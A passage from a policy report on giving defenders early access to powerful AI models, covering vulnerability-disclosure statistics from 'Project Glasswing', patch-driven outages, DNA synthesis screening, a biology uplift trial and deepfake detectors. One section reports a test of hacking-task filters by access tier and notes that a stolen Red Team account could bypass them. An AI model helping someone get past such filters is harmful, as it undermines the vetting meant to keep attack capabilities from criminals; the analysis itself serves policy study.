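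An invented example shows why the bank may waste part of its head start. A breach would cost $100 million in total, but the bank would pay only $30 million, and its customers would bear the rest. The bank can hire up to four teams to search for flaws, at $2 million each. The first would reduce the chance of a breach by 10 percentage points, the second by 5, the third by 3 and the fourth by 1. The first three teams are worth hiring if everyone's losses count, since they would save $10 million, $5 million and $3 million on average. But they would save the bank itself only $3 million, $1.5 million and $0.9 million, so it hires one. It would hire all three if it were liable for the full loss, but a longer window wouldn't change its decision.

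Full liability isn't always best in Gans's model, because the attacker responds to the bank's repairs. An attacker who expects the bank to repair flaws quickly searches harder now, since a flaw that exists today may be gone next month. Some of the bank's extra spending then only offsets the attacker's extra effort, and the extra spending can cost more than the harm it prevents.

Something similar may have happened with Microsoft's Exchange email servers in 2021. Attackers had been using unknown flaws against chosen targets since at least January. In late February, just before Microsoft released its patches on March 2, they began breaking into servers all over the world. Microsoft investigated whether information about the coming patches had leaked. Nobody has shown that a leak caused the rush, but an attacker who knew about the patches would have had a reason to hurry. The announcement of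 Project Glasswing gave anyone with a secret Firefox exploit the same incentive to hurry.

In Gans's model, the attacker can't respond in this way during the window, so the bank can put in more effort without provoking a race. Gans therefore finds that the best level of liability never falls as the window gets longer, and that full liability is best if the window is long enough. But delaying the AI model for everyone else also has a downside, and when it is large, a shorter window with partial liability can be better.

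Real attackers are never completely shut out. During the Glasswing months they could still use older AI models and their own skills, so some of the hurrying could have happened inside the window. Gans also derives the results for a bank that starts with little exposure, unlike a hospital full of old equipment. Liability is also a poor tool for open-source software. The volunteers who maintain the invented scanner library lose nothing when a criminal shuts down a hospital, but making them pay for the damage would probably make them quit. Paying them to maintain it seems more promising.

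The law could instead make AI providers liable. A second paper by Gans examines this for an AI service that attackers, defenders and ordinary customers all buy (abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI*, 2026). Liability raises the price for all of them. Where the target defends itself, attackers and defenders both put in less effort, so attacks succeed just as often but both sides spend less. The higher price also drives away some productive users. If victims expect compensation, they have less reason to invest in defense, which benefits attackers.

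A developer's incentives can make the window too short or too long. Landolt and colleagues note that a company weighs its private cost of delay, so it may release a model earlier than is best for society. Commey points out that controlled access also brings in subscription revenue and makes users dependent on the company. A developer may therefore keep a model restricted after the security benefit has gone, or publish it too soon in order to win customers from a competitor, while other people bear the harm from misuse.

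### What depends on the assumptions

Arora, Telang and Xu; Landolt and colleagues; Commey; and Gans all find that a head start is valuable only for the protective work that someone completes during it. In all four models, waiting longer also stops being worthwhile at some point, at least for some values of the inputs. This second result follows partly from the assumption, made in every model, that waiting has a downside, but it does rule out the idea that a longer head start is always better.

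The models differ widely on how long to wait. In the three-player game, the best window for Mythos Preview is 12 or 24 weeks, depending on the number of flaws. With Commey's baseline values, the best window is 1.72 years, which is close to the calculation's two-year maximum, and Commey warns against treating it as a recommendation. Commey also shows that if a head start is the only benefit of waiting, the best window shrinks toward zero as attackers get substitutes faster.

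The case for withholding a model permanently depends on who the attackers are. In the three-player game, withholding Mythos Preview from both sides is worse than giving it to defenders first, because withholding it gives the defender no advantage. But that game has only one attacker, who is already at work when it begins. Commey adds opportunists who would attack only if a model were easily available. Permanent control can then be the best option, especially if capable attackers are slow to find substitutes. Gans also finds that some conditions favor withholding the model, while others favor staged access or immediate release.

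A more capable AI model doesn't necessarily call for a longer window either. In the three-player game, a bigger jump between the old and new models lengthens the best window because the attacker stays further behind. In Gans's model, when AI makes both sides better at searching for flaws, staged access becomes worthwhile in more situations, but the best window may stay the same or get shorter because defenders also get more done each week.

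None of the three formal models from 2026 uses deployment times measured among defenders who had access to a restricted AI model. Landolt and colleagues took their installation rate from an industry report on 2025, before Mythos Preview existed. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has yet measured, including the time between getting access and having working protection.

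## What happened when defenders got Mythos first

Project Glasswing gives the best available evidence of what defenders do with a head start, because software firms leave a public record when they disclose a flaw. The large firms that got Mythos Preview disclosed many more flaws than before and kept up with repairs. Open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, have fallen far behind.

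### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic's eleven launch partners were Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, the Linux Foundation, the bank JPMorganChase, two security firms (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike) and three hardware makers (NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom). They and the other early members could use the model on their own software and on open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which members would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) sent to the model and $125 per million received. It also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organizations.

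On June 2, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organizations to Project Glasswing, from more than 15 countries and including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet the company's security requirements first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these members could affect more than 100 million people. Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations* cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access.

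At that point Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. In less than three months, the open-weight GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos at building exploits from known flaws. The organizations that joined in June therefore had a head start of about twelve weeks on that kind of attack, roughly half of what the launch partners had.

In August, Anthropic began letting business customers have Mythos 5 scan their code and return a list of flaws with suggested patches, but they couldn't ask it for anything else. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer the model directly. The company also set up a fund with $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

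On October 6, Anthropic opened a larger program with three levels of access, and Glasswing's members moved to the highest one. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules:

| Level | Work it permits | Who can apply | Maximum number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit |
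| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests and exploit development | Organizations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, reviewed together with the US government | 25 |

The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a test of the filters on Claude Opus 5.5 with 50 hacking tasks. For users outside the program, the filters blocked every task at the first request. They blocked 46 tasks at the program's Defense level and none at its Red Team level, where the model completed 34 tasks, as many as with no filters. Anthropic relies on vetting and monitoring to keep criminals out of the Red Team level.

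### Whether access led to more repairs

Mosk used all 176,384 CVEs published from January 2024 through October 2026, plus 720 flaws that appear only in China's national database, and matched each one to the firm whose product it affects. Mosk mainly compares thirteen firms with access (the eleven partners, Anthropic itself, and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of them could gain access later and weaken the comparison.

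The method, called *difference in differences*, asks whether disclosures grew more at the firms with access than at the others. If firm $i$ disclosed $N_{it}$ flaws in month $t$, then

$$\log(1+N_{it}) = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta\,G_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

Here $\alpha_i$ captures the firm's usual level and $\delta_t$ anything that affects all firms in that month. $G_{it}$ is 1 once the firm has officially received Mythos and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the unexplained remainder. Mosk estimates the effect of access, $\beta$, at 0.784. Since $e^{0.784} \approx 2.19$, disclosures rose by about 120 percent relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 extra flaws per firm per month on top of an earlier average of 29.

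Anthropic didn't choose its partners at random, so it matters how much the result depends on the comparison. Converted to percentages, Mosk's main alternatives are:

| Comparison | Estimated change in disclosures |
|---|---|
| Chinese firms, main estimate | +120% |
| Chinese firms, with a separate growth trend for Glasswing firms | +99% |
| 27 well-known Chinese technology firms only | about +90% |
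| Chinese firms, with a separate effect for Claude Opus 4.6 | +63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, through May 2026 | +40% |
| Chinese firms, with an imaginary launch in April 2025 | −3% |

The last row is reassuring because the method should find no effect a year before the launch. The Opus 4.6 row matters more. Chinese firms couldn't use that model either, so part of the 120 percent seems to come from having access to Anthropic's ordinary models. The 40 percent doesn't necessarily contradict the main result, because that comparison has to stop in May, before some of the other firms may have gained access. Even against Chinese firms, the effect was fairly small in April and May, and most of the growth came later. The large effect therefore depends on a period when only Chinese firms can serve as a comparison, and those firms are smaller and disclose under different rules.

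Those rules could have distorted the result if China had started withholding reports of flaws after the launch, but Mosk found no sign that it had. Disclosures of flaws in Chinese products rose from about 157 to 193 a month, and the share disclosed through independent bodies, which don't need the Chinese company's cooperation, hardly changed.

The extra flaws weren't mostly trivial, since high-impact disclosures rose to about two and a half times their earlier level. Memory errors, which AI finds most easily, roughly doubled, and flaws that no automatic test can confirm rose about as much. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, so the firms don't seem to have been clearing a backlog of old reports. Flaws credited to the average firm's own staff rose from about 4 a month to 32, which accounts for roughly a third of the overall increase.

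Mosk measured repair times using records from the Zero Day Initiative, a program that buys flaws from researchers and reports them to the software's makers. It records the day of each report and publishes an advisory once a fix is out. Across 658 flaws, the Glasswing firms became no slower than other firms, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. The Linux distributors who pass fixes on to users also kept pace, with a median delay of one day.

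These figures include only flaws that were fixed and disclosed, so a firm could look just as fast while its backlog of unrepaired flaws grew. Anthropic says it and its early members found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, while Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the thirteen firms. The two numbers cover different groups, but the gap is wide enough that Mosk thinks repair capacity may already be the bottleneck for undisclosed flaws.

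The study's data also end with the vendor. They don't show whether a hospital installed any of the patches, so the study measures only the early part of $D(c)$, the time defenders need.

### Fewer attacks, or only more flaws?

The share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms, from 1.4 percent. The number of exploited flaws didn't change, so the falling share, which Mosk calls "dilution", doesn't show that the head start prevented attacks.

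The arithmetic is easy to check with Mosk's figures. Before the launch, the thirteen firms disclosed about 343 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them within three months:

$$\frac{6.5}{343} \approx 1.9\%.$$

In April and May the firms disclosed about 675 a month, and attackers still exploited about 6.5:

$$\frac{6.5}{675} \approx 1.0\%.$$

The share of flaws that came under attack halved, although the number attacked stayed the same. Mosk estimates a fall of about two thirds over three months, relative to the large non-Chinese firms, but the margin of error easily includes one half. Growth in the total number of flaws could therefore explain the whole fall on its own.

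Zero-days, flaws that attackers were already using when they were disclosed, offer a sharper test. If Glasswing's members had been finding flaws that attackers were about to use, attackers should have had fewer secret flaws left, and the number of zero-days in those firms' products should have fallen. Zero-days did fall as a share of disclosed flaws, by about 70 percent relative to the Chinese firms and 60 percent relative to the large non-Chinese ones. But flaws that firms find by scanning their code are almost never zero-days, so adding thousands of them lowers the share even if attackers carry on as before.

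The number of zero-days did not clearly change, but the thirteen firms together have only about four a month, which is too few to show much. A 95 percent confidence interval calculated from Mosk's estimate runs from a fall of 73 percent to a rise of 84 percent. Even with perfect records, a six-month total that averages 24 would often fall anywhere between 14 and 34 by chance. Mosk also expects any real effect to be delayed, because before the launch attackers had already developed most of the zero-days they used that summer.

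So there's no evidence yet that Glasswing prevented attacks, though there's too little data to rule it out. The data do ease the worry that publishing so many flaws would help attackers. Public exploit code for the firms' flaws increased by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures, but attacks didn't rise with it. A standard scoring system rated the new flaws as likely to be exploited as the old ones. Perhaps attackers already had more known flaws than they could use and kept picking the best.

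This may not last. The count of exploited flaws covers disclosures through May and tracks each for three months, so it ends around the time that anyone could download GLM-5.3. Until then, attackers had to work without a model like Mythos Preview. Better-equipped attackers will still be able to exploit the flaws disclosed that spring on any machine that was never patched.

### The public ledger

Figures from Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, are much less encouraging. Garrity has been checking the public list where Anthropic records the flaws its models find in open-source software. In September, Garrity counted 202 fixed flaws out of Anthropic's total of 26,153 findings, or 0.8 percent. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that in November the count was 217 fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. The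 total had grown to 37,966 by then.

Anthropic's own numbers are different. Its dashboard showed 421 patched flaws in September and 629 in November, and in October the company announced at least 129,000 verified flaws. The figures are easier to reconcile once it's clear whose code each one covers:

| Number | Software covered | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 129,000 | Whatever Glasswing members scanned, including their private code | Verified flaws, April to July |
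| 5,500 | Open-source projects that Anthropic scanned | Verified flaws, April to October |
| 37,966 | The same kind of projects | Possible flaws, before checking, as of November 2 |
| 5,087 | The same | Flaws reported to maintainers |
| 629 | The same | Reported flaws that maintainers have patched, by Anthropic's count |
| 217 | The same | Flaws marked as fixed in the public list, by Garrity's count |

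Almost nobody outside the member companies can check the 129,000 figure. The thirteen firms in Mosk's study disclosed roughly 8,900 flaws from April through September, counting those found by any method. Some of the rest are probably still waiting for repairs, and others may be in software whose flaws are never made public. JPMorganChase, a launch partner, has no CVEs in Mosk's data because a bank doesn't publish flaws in programs that only it uses, so the data can't show how many it fixed.

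The Hacker News quotes Anthropic as saying that more than 33,000 of the verified flaws were rated high or critical, and that the true impact was probably at least five times higher because only some members had answered its survey. Five times 33,000 is more than all the verified flaws in both totals, so the remark makes sense only if the 129,000 is itself a large undercount. In June, Schneier (2026) had already objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking people to trust numbers without releasing the details. His objection still applies to the members' private code, although Mosk's public data confirm that the large firms found and disclosed much more.

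Garrity's low percentages for open-source software depend on an unfair denominator. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the 37,966 as every crash or suspected flaw the model produced before anyone checked it. Maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has reported to them. They had patched 629 of the 5,087 they had heard about, or 12 percent.

The difference between 629 and 217 probably comes from how the public list labels its entries. Garrity's 217 fixed and 4,866 reported flaws add up to 5,083, almost exactly the number Anthropic says it reported. If both counts cover the same reports, about 400 of Garrity's "reported" flaws already have patches. Anthropic keeps most details of a flaw secret until the disclosure deadline passes, which might explain why the list doesn't mark those flaws as fixed. The company hasn't confirmed this, and Garrity suspects careless bookkeeping instead.

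Even 12 percent is a poor result, though many of the reports were recent. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the figure for May 22, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects. By November 2, it had reported more than three times as many, to 680 projects (Anthropic, 2026). Between the September and November counts, maintainers patched 208 flaws, or about 100 a month. At that pace, patching the 4,458 still open would take nearly four years.

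Not all of the findings need fixing. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed, but that includes duplicates and real bugs that a maintainer has no reason to fix. Anthropic also sent 3,225 reports straight to maintainers without any outside check, sometimes at their request. Garrity found in September that, among findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude had rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers agreed that only 51.3 percent were that serious. The security firms, by contrast, gave exactly the same rating as Claude in 88 percent of cases. Maintainers know how people use their software, so their lower ratings are probably the better guide to what needs fixing first.

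The ledger and Mosk's study don't contradict each other, since the firms in the study have paid security teams, while many projects in the ledger depend on volunteers. Those volunteers may have to sort real flaws from false alarms before they can start repairs. The hypothetical scanner library also relies on volunteers, and so does every hospital that uses it.

### The whole software world

In Mosk's data, the total number of CVEs published rose from about 3,800 a month from January 2024 through March 2026 to about 10,500 a month from April through October. The thirteen Glasswing firms account for only roughly a fifth of that increase. Oracle, which wasn't a launch partner, went from 28 a month to 67 in April and May, then to 719 from June through September.

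Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and says attackers still exploit about 1.4 percent of flaws. At that rate, the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026.

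This is the reverse of what happened at the Glasswing firms, where the share fell and the number stayed level. The difference may be because well-staffed firms find flaws before attackers do, while attackers make more use of the flaws that others disclose. But Mosk's count of exploited flaws stops with disclosures from May, while VulnCheck's figures run into the autumn, when attackers had better models. The number of exploited flaws also doesn't show how many victims there were, since attackers may use one flaw against a single company and another against a million routers.

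Attackers haven't shown unusual interest in the flaws that Anthropic and its partners found. The Hacker News reports that Garrity traced 300 published flaws to the group and found that attackers had used two, one in the publishing system Ghost and one in a file-sharing program. At the general rate of 1.4 percent, attackers would have used about four. Chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in five, so this small sample doesn't show that attackers are less likely to use these flaws than others.

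A company that was already falling behind on exploited flaws in 2025 has about twice as many to deal with in 2026, and most of the new ones come from suppliers it can't hurry.

### The outages of November 2026

Installing patches faster has its own dangers. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) lists outages from the first eighteen days of November. A failure grounded flights across the United States for hours, and Microsoft's email and meeting services were down for days. Apple Pay, several banks, United Airlines and the National Security Agency's internal network for classified information also had serious outages.

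Bank executives and NSA officials told Congress that security updates had triggered the failures, Tangermann writes, citing the Washington Sun. A congressional official said organizations were trying to install more patches at once than their systems could handle. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin was "98 percent" certain that there had been no cyberattack, though many people had suspected an AI-driven one, and he blamed new technology running on top of very old computers.

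Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, likewise reported that patches for flaws found by AI had caused some of the failures. Most specialists interviewed for International Business Times' *Cyber Experts Mostly Blame Interconnected Systems and AI 'Patching' For Outages* (2026) agreed, though they also blamed the systems' heavy dependence on one another. Geller (2026), in *'What the hell is going on?'*, expects more trouble as businesses struggle to upgrade aging systems that weren't designed for such conditions.

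This explanation is plausible but not yet well established. The banks and the NSA know their own systems, but their testimony is weaker evidence of why Apple or United had problems. They also have a reason to attribute outages to conscientious patching rather than to intruders. A detailed technical report on each outage, naming the update that failed, would be much stronger evidence than statements to Congress.

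Outages would probably become more common, though, if patches arrive faster and testing doesn't speed up. Anthropic reported in May that a Palo Alto Networks release had contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Suppose one patch in 2,000 causes an outage, and a bank goes from installing 100 patches a month to 500. It would then have an outage every four months on average instead of every 20. If the bank also cut its testing short, each patch would be more likely to cause an outage.

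A longer head start, such as six months, would let a bank test its updates and install them in batches. Counts of fixed flaws don't show this benefit. A bank that expects attackers next week has to choose between leaving a flaw open and risking an outage, and either choice may stop its customers from paying their bills.

### Who was left out

Independent researchers, who earn rewards for finding flaws in companies' code, had no access to Mythos during the first months. Mosk followed 7,237 of them. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' software reported 57 percent fewer flaws there after the launch, but about two and a half times as many in the software of other non-Chinese vendors. They were as likely as before to report a flaw in a given month. This is good news for firms outside the program, which got more attention from skilled people. But part of the decline may have started before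 the launch, and flaw counts don't measure what the researchers earned.

Volunteer maintainers could apply for the model through a separate program, but access alone doesn't give them time to review patches. Anthropic's fund pays in credits, which buy more scanning and suggested patches, and someone still has to decide whether each patch breaks the library for the thousands of products that use it. Small firms have much the same problem and must also pay to meet the program's security rules. From December 15, 2026, even Defense Access will require phishing-resistant logins and ban long-lived access keys. A clinic with one part-time technician may find meeting those requirements harder than using the model.

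Chinese and Russian firms couldn't apply. Mosk compares this restriction to an export control, although a private company imposed it. But people far outside China own Chinese equipment. In Mosk's data, the exploited flaws in Chinese products are mostly in routers and cameras, which criminals link into large networks to attack others. Leaving the makers of such devices without the best tools also leaves their foreign customers exposed, as well as anyone those networks attack.

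### How widely to share

The policy argument for giving defenders better access than attackers predates Mythos. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report by Shaun Ee and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls this *differential access* and describes three approaches. Developers would promote wide use of low-risk capabilities, limit riskier ones to vetted users, and deny access to the most dangerous by default. Even under the strictest approach, some defenders would get access so that they could prepare before attackers have the same capabilities. Anthropic's three levels resemble the middle approach.

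The results of 2026 support giving access to more of the people who write software. The thirteen firms show that a well-staffed vendor can use access to ship fixes, and one vendor's fix can protect millions of customers. To fix the flaw in the hospital's invented scanner, the library's maintainers and the scanner's manufacturer need Mythos and enough staff to use it, but the hospital doesn't need Mythos itself. Ee and Kraprayoon similarly propose building working tools for the defenders who need them most, and Anthropic itself thinks hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will need the strongest capabilities.

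The argument for keeping access narrow is that each new member gives criminals another way in. If each organization had a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of letting a criminal use its account, the chance of this happening at least once in a year would be about 5 percent with 50 members, 18 percent with 200, and over 99 percent with 5,000. The 1-in-1,000 figure is invented, but no realistic level of care would keep the risk low with hundreds of thousands of members. At the Red Team level, one stolen account may be enough to carry out the kind of attack that the filters are meant to stop.

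Offering only the model's results avoids much of this conflict. A maintainer who receives a tested patch gets most of the benefit and can't ask the model for an exploit. But a list of unknown flaws is also valuable to an attacker, and anyone can copy an open-source library into a private account and have it scanned. The model's developer would have to check who is requesting a scan, or send results for open-source code only to that code's maintainers.

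How narrow access should be also depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. Once criminals could download GLM-5.3 in late August, restricting access to Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting known flaws mostly held back people who obeyed the rules. Independent researchers could not apply for a Mythos-class model with reduced filters until October 6, more than five weeks later.

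## Where there is no patch: biology and synthetic media

Mozilla can send a patched version of Firefox to most of its users within days. Nobody can update a human immune system that way, or people's ability to recognize a fake video. AI developers also restrict models because of biological misuse and convincing fakes, so it matters whether the findings from software apply to these fields.

### Defenses against a deliberate outbreak

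Laboratories order custom-made DNA from specialized companies. In *DNA synthesis screening*, the company compares each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and checks the customer's identity. Screening can stop an attack before it starts, while the other main defenses limit an outbreak, whether or not it was deliberate. *Disease surveillance* monitors patients, travelers and sewage for unusual infections. Vaccines prepare people's immune systems, and ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps remove or disable germs in indoor air.

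Surveillance typically provides days or weeks of extra warning. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a US program that tested arriving air travelers found one Omicron subvariant a week before anyone else in the country reported it, and another about six weeks before. That warning helps only if people act on it, so its value depends on how quickly the other defenses can follow.

Screening has a long record, which Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, trace for the United States and Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, extend to other countries:

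| Date | Step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| November 2009 | Five DNA companies announce a common screening protocol | Voluntary |
| October 2010 | US government publishes its first guidance | Voluntary |
| 2023 | US government revises the guidance | Voluntary |
| April 2024 | US framework tells federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen | Condition of funding, due to start in 2025 |
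| October 2024 | UK publishes guidance | Voluntary |
| May 2025 | US president orders a replacement for the 2024 framework within 90 days | None for companies |
| December 2025 | EU proposes a law for everyone who makes or sells synthetic DNA there | Adoption expected in 2027 |
| November 2026 | US government issues the replacement | Condition of funding, in full force from October 2027 |

Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* reports that the five companies of 2009 said they had about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. In February 2026, *Competitive Compliance*, from the advocacy group ARI, cited experts' estimate that 20 percent of synthetic DNA orders still went unscreened. Capacity and orders are different measures, but the screened share seems to have barely changed in sixteen years. As with Heartbleed, the big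 organizations acted early and few of the others followed.

IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) sets its target by number of companies instead, calling for more than 80 percent of the roughly 200 gene synthesis companies to screen by 2030. In the think tank's model, screening by a few companies achieves almost nothing, and the benefit rises quickly once more than half take part. An attacker who can't tell which companies screen has to risk an investigation with every order. IFP compares this to hidden tracking devices in cars, which reduced theft in American cities even though fewer than 2 percent of cars had them. The comparison is probably too hopeful, since a car thief has to get away with it repeatedly and a terrorist may need to succeed only once.

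Companies that screen also pay for checks that their competitors can skip. This may explain why several large ones want screening to be required by law. Senator Cotton's office lists Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies among the supporters of a Senate bill that would cover the whole industry. AI can make these checks cheaper. IFP cites a study in which AI checked customers with similar or better accuracy than a human reviewer, at a cost of $1.18 per customer instead of $14.04.

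### The American rules of November 2026

On November 5, 2026, the White House told recipients of federal money for life science research to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that suppliers must check customers, use screening software that the standards institute NIST has tested, and report flagged orders. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. NTI points out that the policy leaves out privately funded laboratories. They do an estimated 25 percent of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Bills in both chambers of Congress would close this gap, but neither had passed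 when the policy came out.

The policy arrived 15 months after the president's deadline. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that it takes effect in stages over 340 days. That phase-in alone is more than twice as long as defenders' 140-day lead on exploits from known software flaws. The schedule could also slip, because NIST has a lot to do in that time and is not guaranteed the money to do it.

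Screening also needs revising as AI improves. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, write that technical advances in the previous six months had forced them to change their strategy. They work for Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects, and they say they would give screening lower priority if it stopped being robust enough. Preparing for a weaker model therefore only partly prepares screeners for a stronger one. Customer checks and reporting lines to the police will still be useful, but the software that judges sequences may need replacing.

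### How long vaccines and building upgrades take

The Covid-19 vaccines had the fastest development on record. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the first volunteer received a dose about nine weeks later. Britain authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on December 2, 326 days after the genome's publication. The previous record, for mumps, was about four years.

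If AI had made the design step ten times faster, it would have saved less than two days. Trials took up most of the year, and production and delivery then took even longer. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, and IFP notes that these countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines, wants to have a vaccine ready for use within 100 days of identifying a new threat. That requires vaccines against related viruses to have been tested, and factories to be on standby, before the outbreak begins.

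Cleaner air works against airborne germs that nobody has seen before, much as a memory-safe language blocks errors that nobody has found. A school can put a portable filter in a classroom within days, but replacing a ventilation system takes money, contractors and usually a summer when the building is empty. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office estimated that 41 percent of school districts needed to update or replace heating, cooling or ventilation systems in at least half of their schools, about 36,000 schools in all. If such equipment lasts 20 years and owners improve it only when it wears out, they upgrade 5 percent of buildings a year and need ten years to reach half.

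### A trial with 153 novices

A developer deciding how long to restrict a model needs to know how much the model would help someone without training. The largest public experiment on this is a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026). From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. All could search the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

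The study mainly measured how many people completed three core tasks, which included growing cells and assembling DNA. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference is well within what chance could produce. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

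The models may still have helped. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group, and they usually got further before they failed. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The confidence interval for the main result runs from a reduction of about three quarters to an increase of 2.6 times.

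The trial also tested one generation of models, used by people with four hours of training with them. The models often gave wrong answers in the DNA task, and 40 percent of the people with AI never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. A later model could make fewer mistakes or prompt users to upload a picture. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst a frontier model could do.

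The trial's results came out 180 days after it ended. By then Opus 4.6 was out, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 48 days later. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) stated that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant help. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own model, and it covers skilled attackers as well as novices, so it doesn't contradict the trial. But a developer can't justify releasing Fable 5's biology abilities with evidence about models from a year earlier. Laboratory trials take months, so a model's successor may come out before the results do.

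### Restricted access for biologists

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, its filters sent most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. The company planned to let a few researchers use Fable 5 without those filters, while keeping the cybersecurity filters on. In August it narrowed the biology filters, which reduced diversions by about 85 percent. Patients, students and doctors benefited most. Fable 5 still blocked professional research in areas such as virology and drug design.

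Harmful and protective work are hard to tell apart in biology. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) makes a similar argument about tools that help vaccine developers understand an emerging virus. A filter based only on the question can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone who intends harm, so the AI developer has to find out who is asking.

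In late August, about eleven weeks after the public launch of Fable 5, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reported that the company had enrolled the first participants in its restricted program, which it was setting up with the US government. By contrast, software firms had Mythos Preview two months before that launch. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, researchers can now apply for the newer model's advanced abilities through the company's Life Sciences Verification Program.

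Anthropic says its protein designers completed parts of drug design about ten times faster with Mythos 5. In one study, 9 of 14 targets yielded strong drug candidates, which the company is still investigating. Vetted researchers could use the same capabilities to design antibodies, vaccine ingredients and diagnostic tests. The gain would be largest before an outbreak, when a laboratory could work through many families of viruses and test the most promising designs in animals. Once an outbreak starts, trials and manufacturing take most of the time, and a better model shortens those much less.

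### Detectors and convincing fakes

Weaker synthetic media tools in effect came out first, though nobody planned it. The first widely shared face-swap videos appeared in late 2017 and were often easy to spot, so people had years of warning before generators could produce a convincing voice or video from a short description.

Deepfake detectors did not become reliable in that time. In 2020 Facebook published the results of a contest for software that recognizes manipulated videos. The best result on the public test set was 83 percent, but the winning entry was right only 65 percent of the time on videos unlike those its developers had seen. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested leading open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. The detectors' scores for rating fakes as more suspicious than genuine files were 50 percent lower for video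 than on earlier test collections, 48 percent lower for audio and 45 percent lower for images. Commercial detectors did better but didn't match human forensic analysts.

Ordinary viewers are no substitute for specialized detectors. In a Microsoft quiz with results published in 2025, about 12,500 people correctly judged whether images were real 62 percent of the time. General-purpose chatbots aren't specialized detectors either, but many people would ask them, and they can do worse. In January 2026 the rating company NewsGuard removed the visible watermark from videos made with OpenAI's generator Sora and asked three chatbots whether the videos were real. Grok failed to recognize 95 percent of them as fakes, ChatGPT 92.5 percent and Gemini 78 percent.

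Deepfake detectors have the same weakness as OpenAI's GPT-2 detectors: they learn the mistakes of existing generators, and the next generator makes different ones.

### Labels that show where a file came from

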